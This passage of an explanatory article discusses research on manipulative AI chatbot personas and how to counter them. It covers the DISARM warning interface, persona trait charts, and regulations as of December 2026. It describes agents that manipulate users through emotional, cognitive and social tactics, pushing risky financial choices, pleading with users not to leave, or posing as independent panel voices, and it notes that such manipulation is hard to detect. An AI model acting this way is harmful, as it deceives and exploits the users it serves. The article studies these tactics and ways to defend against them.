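The agent's effect was probably smaller than the measured 15.3 points. The researchers offered each person topics on which that person's belief and confidence had been lowest, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people give them a second time. The experiment also had no honest agent for comparison. But neither problem affects the comparison between warned and unwarned people, which was the purpose of the experiment.

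### Can warnings protect people?

The other 238 participants talked to the same agent through DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulation as it happens. After the agent's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small tag under each manipulative reply, labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and its hidden aim. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far.

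With DISARM, belief in the agent's statement rose by only 3.3 points, 78% less than without it. After adjustment for topic, the difference was about 12 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 16). The estimate is fairly precise, and the effect is large for an interface that did not tell users what to believe.

People's opinions of the agent fell too. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

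| Rating | Difference with DISARM (d) |
|---|---|
| Ethical | −0.85 |
| Had good intentions | −0.84 |
| Reliable | −0.78 |
| Capable | −0.52 |
| Plan to act on at least some of the advice | −0.52 |

The warnings lowered the agent's ethical rating more than they lowered people's plans to use its advice. Someone can decide that an adviser is dishonest and still follow some of its advice. The gap may be less worrying than it looks, because the question asked about "at least some" of the advice, some of which may have been harmless. Smith and colleagues also didn't test whether the two effects differed significantly or observe whether anyone acted on the advice.

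Most people did not confront the agent. They carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages, argued with what the agent had said in 28.4%, and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%. People who more often carried on without objecting moved further towards the agent's aim, but this may be because people who were harder to persuade were also quicker to object.

The experiment can't show whether warnings help people follow good advice and reject bad advice, because every participant had a manipulative agent and none had an honest one. A prominent notice about manipulation might also make people reject sound advice. A better test would add an honest agent, with and without occasional false alarms, and count how much good and bad advice people followed.

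DISARM also had information that it would lack in ordinary use, because the agent had to choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface read that plan. When two of the researchers labelled tactics using only the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). An AI classifier scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against their labels, barely above chance. A company that wants to manipulate its users won't disclose its assistant's plans, so for now this kind of warning is most useful to companies checking their own assistants, or to regulators who can demand access.

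### Does showing a chatbot's traits earn trust?

Another protection is to show people what a persona is like before they talk to it. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot that ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. About half saw a circular chart that used persona vectors to predict how strongly their prompt would bring out each of 16 traits, including empathy, honesty and sycophancy.

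After chatting with the persona they had created, people who had seen the chart trusted it more than the other group did (5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7, p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues' conclusion that the chart increased trust is doubtful, because the same group had reported slightly higher trust before seeing the chart, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437).

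If the chart did raise trust, there is little evidence that the extra trust was justified. People who saw the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour than people who didn't. They also revised their prompts about as often (1.64 versions on average, compared with 1.58) and ended up with similar chatbots.

Before seeing the chart, people expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than it predicted. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers converted people's ratings to the chart's scale, but taken at face value, the chart should have made many people more cautious. One participant noticed that the chart gave honesty a low score despite an explicit instruction. The chatbot then said something false, so lower trust would have been the right response.

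The predictions matched the prompts better for some traits than for others. When test prompts asked for a trait at five different strengths, the strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, a little over half for sycophancy, and only 34% for making things up. These tests compared scores with what the prompts asked for, not with what the chatbots later said.

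A display of a chatbot's personality traits would deserve trust if it led people to trust honest chatbots more and sycophantic ones less. Measuring average trust can't show whether it does. A company could even add an attractive chart to reassure people, and no chart of personality traits would show that the chatbot earns a commission.

### What the rules cover in December 2026

Governments have begun to regulate personas directly, and some AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave.

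| Rule | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation (since February 2025) | No purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or hardship. |
| EU AI Act, disclosure (since August 2026) | Chatbots must let people know that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. |
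| California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243 (since January 2026) | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. Operators need a procedure for users who mention suicide, and must remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours. |
| China's interim measures on humanlike AI services (since July 2026) | Providers must disclose that the service is AI, must not manipulate users emotionally and must let them leave easily. |
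| OpenAI's Model Spec | Models should not steer users towards an agenda of their own, flatter them or encourage reliance at the expense of real relationships. |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) | Businesses may give Claude another name and personality, but may not use it to manipulate users against their interests. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. |

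China's measures fit the farewell tactics best, since a plea to stay is both emotional pressure and an obstacle to leaving. The EU's ban would probably not cover most of them, because another 82 seconds of chat is not significant harm. It might apply if an app kept a vulnerable person talking night after night. California's law has no general ban on these tactics. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

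Telling people they are talking to an AI does little to solve this problem. Everyone who met Jessie knew she was a chatbot, but many still stayed to be polite. Disclosure does address a different deception, where an AI passes for a person. Most students, for example, took the contrarian agent for a classmate.

A staged panel could satisfy every disclosure rule in the table by labelling its four personas as AI. None of these rules clearly requires a company to disclose that the voices share one model or that the company has picked the winner. The EU's ban could apply if the panel caused serious harm, for instance by leading people into ruinous investments. For rota software, ordinary consumer law on misleading advertising and undisclosed commissions would probably work better. California's law probably would not cover the panel, because it deals with chatbots that can meet social needs and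 exempts many that only serve business purposes.

A hidden purpose is harder to police because outsiders may have no evidence of it. The agent that pushed people towards risky financial decisions might well break the EU's ban, but a regulator reading its replies would face the same difficulty as the DISARM researchers. To prove a breach, the regulator would need the system prompt, the company's records or many test conversations.

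The two companies' documents cover much of what the laws miss, including flattery and small manipulations that do no serious harm. But they apply only to each company's own models, and only as far as training makes those models comply. A business can choose a different model, or write the manipulative line itself, as the researchers did for Jessie, which no training would prevent. The documents also don't rule out ordinary salesmanship. A shop may reasonably have its assistant recommend the shop's own products, and a persona that does this very warmly and never mentions the alternatives could comply with the wording of most of these rules.

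Farewells are probably the easiest place to start enforcing rules against manipulation, because an inspector can test them without access to a company's code or prompts. She can say goodbye to a chatbot 200 times and count the replies that try to stop her from leaving.
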